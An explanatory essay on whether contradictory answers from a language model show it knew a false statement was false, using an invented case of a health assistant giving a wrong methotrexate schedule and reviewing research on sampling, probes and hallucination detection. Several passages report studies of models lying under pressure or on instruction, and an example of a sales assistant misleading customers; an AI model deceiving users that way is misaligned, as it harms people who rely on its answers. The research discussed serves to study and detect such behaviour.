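# Inconsistent answers as evidence that an AI system knew a statement was false

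## The argument from inconsistent answers and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer questions in ordinary language. It often gives different answers to the same question. When one answer is false and another is correct, some people conclude that the program knew the truth when it gave the false answer, which was therefore worse than a mistake. This is the argument from inconsistent answers. It matters to researchers who measure honesty in AI systems. It may also matter to courts, because some legal claims succeed only if the speaker knew that a statement was false.

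In an invented case, a company offers a health assistant that runs on a language model. A user who has been chatting with it about several other medicines mentions a new prescription of methotrexate tablets for rheumatoid arthritis and asks how often to take them. The assistant answers "once a day". The user follows the advice and becomes seriously ill. The user's lawyer later opens new conversations with the same assistant and asks how often people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate. The assistant answers "once a week", which is right. The lawyer tries other wordings and another format, and gets the same answer. The lawyer concludes that the assistant knew its answer to the user was false.

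The medicine is real, and people make the same mistake with it. The FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, the American label as revised in May 2026, gives a starting dose of 7.5 mg once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, and its boxed warning reports deaths after patients mistakenly took the tablets once a day. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains that some cancer regimens do require daily doses, so the assistant's false answer would be correct if the question were about one of those regimens.

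The assistant's reply to the user is the *disputed statement*, a false statement whose maker allegedly knew it was false. The *disputed context* is everything the model had been given when it replied (the company's instructions, the earlier conversation, and any documents and settings). The lawyer asked a *neutral question*, which is a question about the same fact that adds no hint and gives no reason to answer falsely. *Re-elicitation* means asking for the same fact again in a different wording, format, setting or conversation.

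### How a language model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as layers of connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that the first stage trains the model to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. Later stages train it to answer questions and follow instructions. After that, the weights stay fixed until the developer updates the model, and ordinary conversations do not change them.

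*Stored information* means information that training has encoded in a model's weights, whether or not a given question brings it out. For example, if training left any trace of the dosing schedule of methotrexate, that trace is somewhere in the weights, not in a table that someone typed in.

Information can also reach an answer through the context, which is the text available to the model when it answers. Anthropic likens the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. A health assistant's context may include pages that the surrounding software has fetched from a drug database. This is one reason to distinguish the model from the system, which is the whole product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

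If the company has not updated the model in between, the lawyer's conversations run on the same weights as the user's did, but with a different context. Unless the company has added a memory feature, that context contains nothing the assistant told the user. The assistant therefore has no record of its earlier answer, whereas a witness who changes her story can usually remember the earlier version.

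A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, and one token is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the context before the next step.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model first gives each candidate token a raw score. The software divides the scores by the temperature and then converts them into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python describes. Writing z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

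p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the assistant has reached the point where the next token will be "weekly" or "daily", that their scores are 2 and 1, and that every other token has a negligible chance. At temperature 1, "daily" comes up 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure falls to 12%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 38%. The weights, the context and the scores are the same in all three cases.

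A different context can change the scores even when the weights stay the same. A long conversation about medicines that people take every morning might raise the score of "daily" from 1 to 3. The wrong answer would then have a 73% chance at temperature 1.

The assistant can contradict itself in two ways. It can give different answers to the same input under the same settings, which is *variation within a condition*. Its *correctness rate* can also differ stably between two kinds of input, such as the disputed context and neutral questions, which is a *difference between conditions*. The correctness rate is the share of correct answers when someone repeats one question many times under fixed conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs, to both identical and similar inputs, among the shortcomings of current systems.

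An investigator cannot simply turn off the randomness. Even a temperature of zero does not make the results fully repeatable, according to Real Python, and some vendors have withdrawn the setting. Anthropic's interface, for example, rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The tokens in that reasoning are drawn at random too, so one early draw can affect everything that follows. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), developers cannot disable that model's reasoning, and the reasoning text is hidden by default. A lawyer may therefore have the assistant's final answer without the text that led to it.

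### False statements, errors and knowing falsehoods

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believes. A false statement is an honest error if the speaker does not realise it is false, and a *knowing falsehood* if the speaker believes or knows, when making it, that it is false.

The words "at that moment" matter because people make honest errors about things they know well. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give a classic example from psychology in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people readily answer "two" without lying, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

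The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) describes an elderly woman whose doctor prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. The pharmacy mislabeled the prescription as 15 mg daily, and she took it daily until her three-month supply ran out. Whoever prepared the label could quite possibly have given the right schedule if a colleague had asked. The ISMP suspects that habit causes such errors, since most people are more used to daily medicines than to weekly ones.

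*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of lying that requires both knowing that a statement is false and intending the listener to accept it as true. The argument from inconsistent answers concerns only knowledge, so even if it succeeded, it would not establish intent.

An injured user suffers the same harm whether or not the assistant knew its statement was false, but the difference can decide which legal claims are available. A negligence claim concerns careless conduct, and the plaintiff can win it without showing that anybody knew a statement was false. Errors alone can be expensive: *Improper prescribing leads to toxicity and death*, a legal commentary, discusses a methotrexate case in Missouri that ended in a $2.2 million settlement. Fraud typically requires *scienter*, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge of falsity, and perjury and some defamation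 claims have comparable requirements. The argument from inconsistent answers would appeal to the user's lawyer because the assistant has no diary or colleagues to provide evidence of what it knew, but the lawyer can easily get more answers from it.

Some writers hold that no AI system can knowingly say something false. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), current systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, whereas these systems are purely formal processes. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, likewise treats AI falsehoods as errors that arise without beliefs or communicative goals.

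*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lends this view some theoretical support by arguing that training objectives would lead models to produce errors even if the training text contained none. If so, a model can produce a falsehood without knowing that it is false. It does not follow that every falsehood arises this way, and the lawyer has more specific evidence than errors in general, because this assistant gives the right answer elsewhere.

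### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the lawyer's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The system asserted a falsehood.
2. Elsewhere, it answers the same question correctly.
3. So it holds the correct information.
4. That information was available to it when it made the disputed statement.
5. Holding available information amounts to knowing.

Conclusion: when the system made the disputed statement, it knew that the statement was false.

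The transcripts bear most directly on premises 1 and 2. One contains "once a day" and the others contain "once a week". Premise 1 also requires that the system asserted the statement, meaning it put the statement forward as true. A health assistant that answers a patient's direct question comes about as close to asserting as a language model can. The same words would not count as an assertion if the system wrote them for a novelist, in a scene about a careless doctor.

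Premise 3 infers knowledge from answers, and researchers have set very different standards for this inference. Kim and colleagues treat knowledge as accessible if even one equivalent paraphrase, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the correct answer without adding a hint. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a stricter standard. They generated six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five at a temperature of 0.5, and credited the model with high knowledge only if all six contained the correct answer. The lawyer would need only one answer of "weekly" to meet the first standard, but would need it in all six answers to meet the second.

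*Accessible information* here has the weaker sense of stored information that appears in the answer to at least one question without hints. Kim and colleagues say that they use "knowledge" loosely, and that nobody can verify from outside whether a model truly possesses a piece of it.

The lawyer's questions came later and in other contexts, so the argument also needs premise 4, which extends the result to the earlier, disputed context. Models often fail in one context on facts that they get right in another. Simhi and colleagues picked out the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the surrounding text and asked them again. Across three fairly small models and two sets of questions, between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong. The error rates were highest when the text before the question contained other wrong answers, but models made some errors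 even when instructed to be "entirely factual and precise". With that instruction, one model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal switched to the Arctic fox.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that tests the same gap in a different way. A model chooses between a correct candidate and a distractor, and separate questions test the two facts that settle the choice. One configuration of Claude got both facts right for 76% of the items, yet chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its wrong choices. Such errors are not always close to guesses, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers that models give with high certainty to questions they otherwise answer correctly. The pattern in the lawyer's transcripts is therefore ordinary. Anyone who accepts premise 5, and accepts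 premise 4 for every case of this kind, has to conclude that language models constantly say things they know to be false.

Premise 5 is a claim about what knowing is. A printed drug label contains the right schedule for anyone to read, but the label doesn't know it. The difference between the assistant and the label could be *belief* in a working sense, meaning a state that makes a system answer and act, across many situations, as if something were true. Ren and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of France. A model that believes the capital is Paris will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France wants to reach the capital. They acknowledge that it remains disputed whether models believe anything in the human sense.

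Ren and colleagues also turned a careful version of the argument into a test. They first give a model an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They then ask a neutral question about the same fact three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers disagree, the test records no belief and therefore no lie. If they agree with one another and contradict what the model stated under pressure, it records a lie. Among the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, all from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

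The methotrexate case lacks one ingredient of that test. The test supplies a reason to state the falsehood, and nothing in the user's conversation gave the health assistant any evident reason to say "daily". This affects how much the contradiction is worth as evidence. A pattern of answers supports the claim that a system knew only so far as the pattern is more expected if the system knew than if it did not. (Statisticians express the comparison as a likelihood ratio.)

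The pharmacy label shows how the rule works. Suppose the person who prepared it says "weekly" when a colleague asks the next morning. We would expect that answer equally after a deliberate falsehood or an honest slip, so the contradiction, though striking, is almost no evidence of which one occurred.

Suppose instead that the pharmacy's records show "daily" on the labels of customers who pay by the tablet and "weekly" on everyone else's. Accidental errors would be unlikely to match how customers pay, so these contradictions are evidence that the pharmacist knew some labels were wrong. Likewise, the lawyer's transcripts are evidence that the health assistant knew its statement was false only to the extent that a system unaware of its error would have been unlikely to produce them.

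## What it could mean for a language model to know a fact

The lawyer's word "knew" could mean at least four things. It could mean that the weekly schedule was stored in the model's weights, or that the assistant would also give it in answer to at least one question without hints. It could mean that the assistant gives it reliably across the ordinary ways of asking. Or it could mean that the schedule played a part in the computation that produced the disputed words "once a day".

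People show the same differences. Someone who cannot recall a neighbour's name until a friend mentions the street has stored the name but has no stable disposition to produce it. Whoever mislabeled the elderly woman's methotrexate was probably not using the right schedule at that moment, even if they could have stated it if asked. A liar, by contrast, has to use the truth in order to avoid it. Premise 3 of the lawyer's argument requires only that the information be stored. Premise 5, that holding available information amounts to knowing, is much more plausible for information in use than for information that is only stored in the weights.

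### From correct answers to stored information

A correct answer usually means that the weights encode the information, but the software around the model may instead have fetched the dosing schedule from a drug database. In that case, the answer is little evidence of what the weights encode. The model may also have guessed. Few dosing schedules are in common use, so a system that picked among them at random would answer "once a week" fairly often.

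Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, argue that a model can know something only where we can exclude luck. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. GPT-4, as of July 2023, gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When all 32 answers for a person agreed, the date was right 90.8% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore excludes many lucky guesses, but not errors the model repeats. A smaller model, Falcon-7B, gave the same date every time for 20 people and was right about one of them.

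Even when luck plays no part, a model can store a fact without reliably recalling it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define and measure storage and recall separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked a model each question eight times. A model "encodes" a fact if it is correct more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that begin with the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. It "knows" the fact only if it is correct more than half the time on each of four questions asked without that passage. Two of these questions follow the order of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

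GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they couldn't reason first. Most models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could pick it from a list. This suggests that when models failed to recall a fact, they had often encoded it but couldn't access it.

By this definition, a model could encode the methotrexate schedule and still be of no use to a patient who asks about it in the normal way, without first pasting in the encyclopedia passage that precedes the answer.

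### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge without relying on any single answer. A model's output varies with the wording and with the method of drawing tokens, so it is unclear which output should count. They look instead at how a model scores all the plausible answers to a question, and they ask how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

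K_q = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is a plausible incorrect one, Ω is the set of all such pairs, and S is the scoring method. The bracketed term equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so K_q is the share of pairs in Ω that the model ranks correctly. The degree of knowledge of a fact, K, is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question, and a model has full knowledge of the fact when K equals 1.

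The result depends on which score is used as S. External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, such as its probability of producing an answer, or of calling that answer correct when asked to judge it. Internal scores may also use the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Gekhman and colleagues' internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using those numbers.

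One of their real examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so anyone who simply asked it would probably have got the answer "BMW". "Volvo" still ranked above the other three wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" came last, so K_q was 3/8. When the model judged each candidate in turn, K_q was 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, for a K_q of 1. By this measure, the model had either full knowledge of the answer or rather little, depending on how the candidates were scored.

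The full study covered three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and about 1,700 questions for each. The questions were about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was not among them. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions, which they filtered so that the probe could not learn the test answers from them.

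In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe measured more knowledge than the best external score did. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so with an external score of 0.5, a 40% gap would mean an internal score of 0.7.

The most striking cases were facts that the models never expressed at all. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe nevertheless ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, although the model had not produced it once. (A stricter count, which also requires the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, comes to 7.2%.)

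Failing to find a correct answer therefore does not prove ignorance. Suppose the company, in its defence, asked the assistant a neutral question 1,000 times and got "once a day" every time. That would be strong evidence that the question does not draw out the weekly schedule, but only weak evidence that the schedule is missing from the weights, because a different method might find it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer simple factual questions draws out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly.

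A different wording of the question might also have been enough to get the correct answer. The definition of knowledge in *Inside-Out* averages over wordings, but the study used only one wording per question to save computation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that looks hidden inside a model may just need the right context.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give reasons for caution about a stronger reading of the probe results, that the model inwardly recognised the right answer and said something else. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the model answered "yes" every time. Yet when a probe was given one valid and one invalid conclusion, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time.

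The model's own output scores contained most of this apparently hidden knowledge. The lead of "yes" over "no" was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs, but the model favored "yes" so strongly overall that it always scored higher than "no". When Villuri and colleagues shifted the cut-off by a single constant, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe improved on the output scores by less than one percentage point.

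This does not explain the 40% gap, because K_q compares answers to the same question. Raising all their scores by the same amount would leave K_q unchanged, so a badly placed cut-off could not have produced the gap. Villuri and colleagues also used artificial logic and maze tasks, so their findings may have little bearing on the recall of facts. But they do show that someone who reads only a model's words can badly underestimate the information in its probabilities.

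They also repeat a long-standing warning that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it. A botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, for example, but the tree does not use that record. It is also not always clear what a probe has detected. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving only the conclusions, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions 82% of the time, presumably because many of the invalid ones sounded odd. A perfect internal ranking of methotrexate schedules would therefore be good evidence of stored information, but it would not show that the assistant used that information when it told the user "once a day".

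### Errors despite knowledge

Simhi and colleagues divided false answers into errors from ignorance, where the model lacks the correct information, and errors despite knowledge, where it has the information and still answers wrongly. They counted six correct answers out of six as knowledge and none out of six as ignorance, and set aside everything in between.

Errors despite knowledge were easier to correct than errors from ignorance. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text, corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and the setting, but never more than 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later changed the models' hidden states instead, pushing them away from those typical of errors and towards those typical of correct answers. On one set of trivia questions,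 this corrected 13–21% of the errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of the other errors.

The distinction seems real, although the ignorance label is less reliable than the knowledge label. Six wrong answers cannot prove ignorance if even 1,000 do not. The treatments corrected a few errors labeled as ignorance, and the model probably knew the right answer in some of those cases.

*HACK* describes errors despite knowledge as "dishonest", which it defines as any answer that does not align with the model's internal knowledge. The label therefore adds no evidence about awareness or purpose. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use a definition closer to what most people mean by dishonesty, in which a model lies when it knowingly generates a falsehood to achieve some further objective. Their example is a sales assistant that misleads customers about a product to sell more of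 it.

Many errors despite knowledge have no such objective. Replacing Greenland's polar bear with an Arctic fox, for instance, has no obvious benefit for anyone. Two models also tend to get different facts wrong, even among the facts that both know, which looks more like faulty recall than a shared response to something in the prompt.

A system can confidently repeat a falsehood about a fact it usually gets right and still have no reason to deceive, so confidence and repetition don't make such an error a lie. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, between 10% and 40% of the errors made despite knowledge passed the threshold for high certainty. Some of the same confident errors recurred when the prompt changed. For one model, the overlap between two prompts was 27%, compared with less than 4% for errors picked at random.

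An experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests that deliberate falsehoods may leave different traces in a model than ordinary errors do. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to lie and then switched off some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Disabling 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the false answers to the model's ordinary error rate, so the lies apparently depended on parts of the model that ordinary errors did not. But the experiment tested only instructed lies in one small model, and it did not single out errors the model made despite knowing the right answer. It does illustrate the kind of evidence that could bear on what knowledge a model was using when it answered. The user's lawyer cannot collect such evidence, because the lawyer can only exchange messages with the assistant.

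### The methotrexate case under each definition

Suppose the lawyer asked several neutral questions many times each, and nearly all the answers were "once a week". Whether the assistant "knew" the schedule still depends on how we define knowing.

| Sense of "know" | What it requires | Did the assistant know? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information | The weights encode the weekly schedule | Very likely, unless a database supplied the answers |
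| Accessible information | At least one question without hints brings it out | Yes, with the same proviso |
| Stable disposition | Ordinary questions bring it out nearly every time | Yes for neutral questions; unknown for chats like the user's |
| Full knowledge by internal ranking | A probe ranks every correct schedule above every incorrect one | Unknown without access to the weights |
| Information in use | The schedule played a part in producing the disputed statement | Unknown; the lawyer's answers come from other contexts |
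| Belief in the working sense | The assistant answers and acts, across many situations, as if the schedule were weekly | Not shown; the lawyer asked only about the schedule itself |

The lawyer and the company could agree on every transcript and still disagree about whether the system knew its statement was false. The lawyer would point to information the system could access, and the company would point to the lack of any evidence about which information the system was using when it made the statement.

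The stable disposition is less of a middle ground than it appears, because someone has to decide which situations count as ordinary. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time on neutral questions and 27% of the time after a long chat about daily medicines. It has a stable disposition if only isolated questions count as ordinary, but not if conversations like the user's count too. Patients do take several medicines at once, so excluding such conversations would need a reason.

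Whether a model is using information is also a matter of degree. If "once a week" still had a 27% chance when the assistant answered the user, the schedule had evidently influenced the probabilities, but that falls far short of the assistant having registered that "once a day" was false.

### Whether a model can believe anything

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On that analysis, the first four rows of the table omit belief, since a system could meet all of them without believing anything. Some writers think that language models never believe anything. Jacomy and Borra mention Bender and colleagues (2021) as an example of work that rejects on principle the idea that a model can know things.

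Doing only arithmetic doesn't rule out having beliefs, since one could equally say that brains only do chemistry. A better argument that models lack beliefs starts from what beliefs are for. Someone who believes that methotrexate is a weekly medicine regards that as true, and has reason to give up the belief on learning otherwise. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so a model does well if it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims. Later training favours correct answers only insofar as graders approve them. On this view, the model's internal states concern which words are likely to come next. The words match the facts because people with beliefs wrote most of the text, just as a printed drug label is accurate because somebody checked it.

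If that is right, more transcripts cannot help the lawyer, because a good enough predictor of text would produce all of them. The sceptic can also explain the contradiction by pointing out that the two contexts were different, so different words were likely to follow. Saying that the assistant "knew" seems to add nothing to that explanation.

The usual reply is that a working sense of belief is enough. Experiments can partly settle whether a system has a belief in this sense. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) treat belief as a degree of confidence that ought to respond to evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with and without supporting passages. On science questions, a helpful passage raised GPT-4o's stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.986 and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%, roughly as one would hope. But an irrelevant passage, which should have changed nothing,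 lowered its confidence to 0.861, and across the tests conflicting evidence did not consistently lower confidence. These two models, both now old, only partly had beliefs in this sense.

Talk of belief in the working sense can also explain behavior, despite the complaint that it explains nothing. If the assistant believes that the schedule is weekly, we can expect it to question a prescription for arthritis that reads "daily", to set a reminder for one day of the week, and to warn a patient who mentions taking a tablet every morning. We can predict all three from a single assumption, and any of the predictions could turn out to be wrong. A printed label would do none of these things. People also judge one another's beliefs largely by what they say and do.

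The working sense is the more useful of the two positions for a dispute about a particular statement. The sceptic may be right about the nature of belief, but scepticism settles every case before anyone has looked at the evidence. It also rules out honest error as well as lying, because someone who makes an honest error believes something false. The working sense makes premise 5 testable, but harder for the lawyer to prove. A few correct answers about the schedule are no longer enough, because the assistant must behave as if it holds the belief in many kinds of situation. These include the user's own conversation, in which the assistant answered as if the schedule were daily.

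## Random sampling and degrees of correctness

So far, the assistant has almost always answered "once a week" to the lawyer's neutral questions. Suppose instead that the lawyer asks 20 times, each in a new conversation, and gets "once a week" three times. The lawyer files those three transcripts and argues that the assistant must hold the right schedule, since otherwise it could not have produced it. Simple arithmetic shows that this is very weak support for premise 3.

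### How easily a correct answer turns up

Let p be the correctness rate for a question and n the number of separate conversations in which someone asks it. Each answer has a probability of 1 − p of being wrong, so all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and

P(at least one correct answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has probability p = 0.15 of answering correctly on each try, it has a 96% chance of giving at least one correct answer in n = 20 tries. On a yes/no question, a system that in effect flips a coin has p = 0.5 and a 97% chance of giving at least one correct answer in five tries.

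| Correctness rate | At least one correct in 5 tries | At least one correct in 20 | At least one correct in 100 | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | practically never |
| 15% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% | practically never |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | one in a million |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 36% |

An investigator who keeps asking can get a correct answer from a system that gives one at almost any rate above zero. If the system answers correctly with probability p on each try, about 3/p tries give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. That is about 300 tries at a rate of 1% and 3,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

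The formula assumes the tries are independent and share one correctness rate. This holds when each try is a new conversation with identical input, but not when the question is repeated within one conversation, because the first answer is then part of the context for the second. If the lawyer varies the wording, the rate may change from question to question, but the chance of at least one correct answer still rises with every try.

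Machine learning researchers call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between success in one attempt and success in k attempts reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. But a model can also succeed by luck, as Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k*. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries per problem, the model solved every one at least once. But a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would have about a 97% chance of hitting any given answer within 100 tries.

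The same comparison applies to methotrexate. A system that knows nothing about the drug and picks at random among "daily", "twice daily", "weekly" and "monthly" will say "weekly" at least once in 20 tries 99.7% of the time. A system that has the schedule stored can hardly do better than that, so a single correct answer barely favours one hypothesis over the other. The proportion of correct answers is much more informative. The random picker would average five correct answers in 20, and the lawyer's assistant gave three. Random picking would produce 20 correct answers out of 20 only about once in a trillion attempts. The lawyer's three transcripts are therefore weak evidence unless they are considered with the other 17.

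A system can also answer yes/no questions correctly by guessing or by favouring one answer. SciTechDaily describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each one. The ten answers agreed for only about 73% of the hypotheses, and several split five to five. Accuracy in the 2025 round was 80%, but guessing alone would give 50%, so the system got only 60% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, since (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. It also recognised false hypotheses as false only 16.4% of the time. A system this biased towards "true" will repeatedly get most true statements right, whatever information it has about them.

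### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, where a vendor still allows it, makes the software take the most likely token at every step. In theory, the same input should then always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

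The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When the engineers replaced the relevant routines with ones that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

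Fixing the seed, the starting point of the random number generator, does not make the model's arithmetic reproducible. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of the draw, and that reproducible arithmetic requires changes to the serving software.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices that a very small model made when requests were processed alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the scores of the top two candidates were within 0.05 of each other. Such changes add up over a long text. When a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions.

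A contradiction at temperature zero can thus arise in two ways. The top-ranked word at the decisive step may switch between "weekly" and "daily", which suggests that the model scored them almost equally. Or a harmless difference in earlier wording, like the one about Feynman's birthplace, may change the context for the rest of the answer and lead to a different claim. Neither gives much reason to say that the model knew the statement was false.

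Answers at temperature zero also don't show how close the probabilities were. Whether "weekly" has a 73% or a 51% chance at temperature 1, it will be the answer practically every time at temperature zero. If something in the chat lowers that chance to 27%, the answer will be "daily" practically every time instead. If the answer were "weekly" in all 20 of the lawyer's transcripts at temperature zero, they would be much weaker evidence of a stable disposition than 20 such transcripts at temperature 1.

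### Scattered answers as a sign of ignorance

The lawyer treats an occasional correct answer as a sign of knowledge, but researchers who try to detect errors have mostly treated inconsistency as a sign that the model does not know. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul et al., 2023) is based on the idea that repeated answers should agree if the model knows a fact, whereas invented details should vary. It draws up to 20 further answers to the same request and checks whether they support each statement in the original answer. The lawyer could use this method because it needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities.

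Simple comparisons of wording make a poor check, because "once a week" and "every seven days" look different and mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring how widely the meanings vary. Their method has three steps. First it draws several answers to the same question. Then it sorts them into clusters, using another language model to judge whether two answers each imply the other. Finally it computes the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of spread:

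SE = − Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into cluster c. When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in cluster c can replace P(c).

If eight of ten answers about methotrexate mean "weekly", in various wordings, and two mean "daily", the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all mean different things. Eight answers of "daily" and two of "weekly" would also give 0.50, because the formula doesn't consider which meaning is correct.

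Farquhar and colleagues give a medical example that resembles the lawyer's transcripts. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They call the wrong answer a confabulation because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that incompatible answers to the same question indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief".

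The lawyer's reading and the researchers' reading conflict less than they seem to, because the pattern of wrong answers is also informative. Suppose two assistants each say "weekly", the correct answer, three times in 20. The first says "daily" the other 17 times, while the second spreads its wrong answers over "daily", "twice daily", "every other day" and "monthly". Both are correct 15% of the time, but the entropy is 0.42 for the first and 1.60 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five possible answers. The second assistant appears to be guessing. The first strongly tends towards one wrong answer, which could come from a misconception or from something that suppresses the right answer, and entropy does not distinguish between these causes. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) raises the same general objection, that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty without revealing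 its cause.

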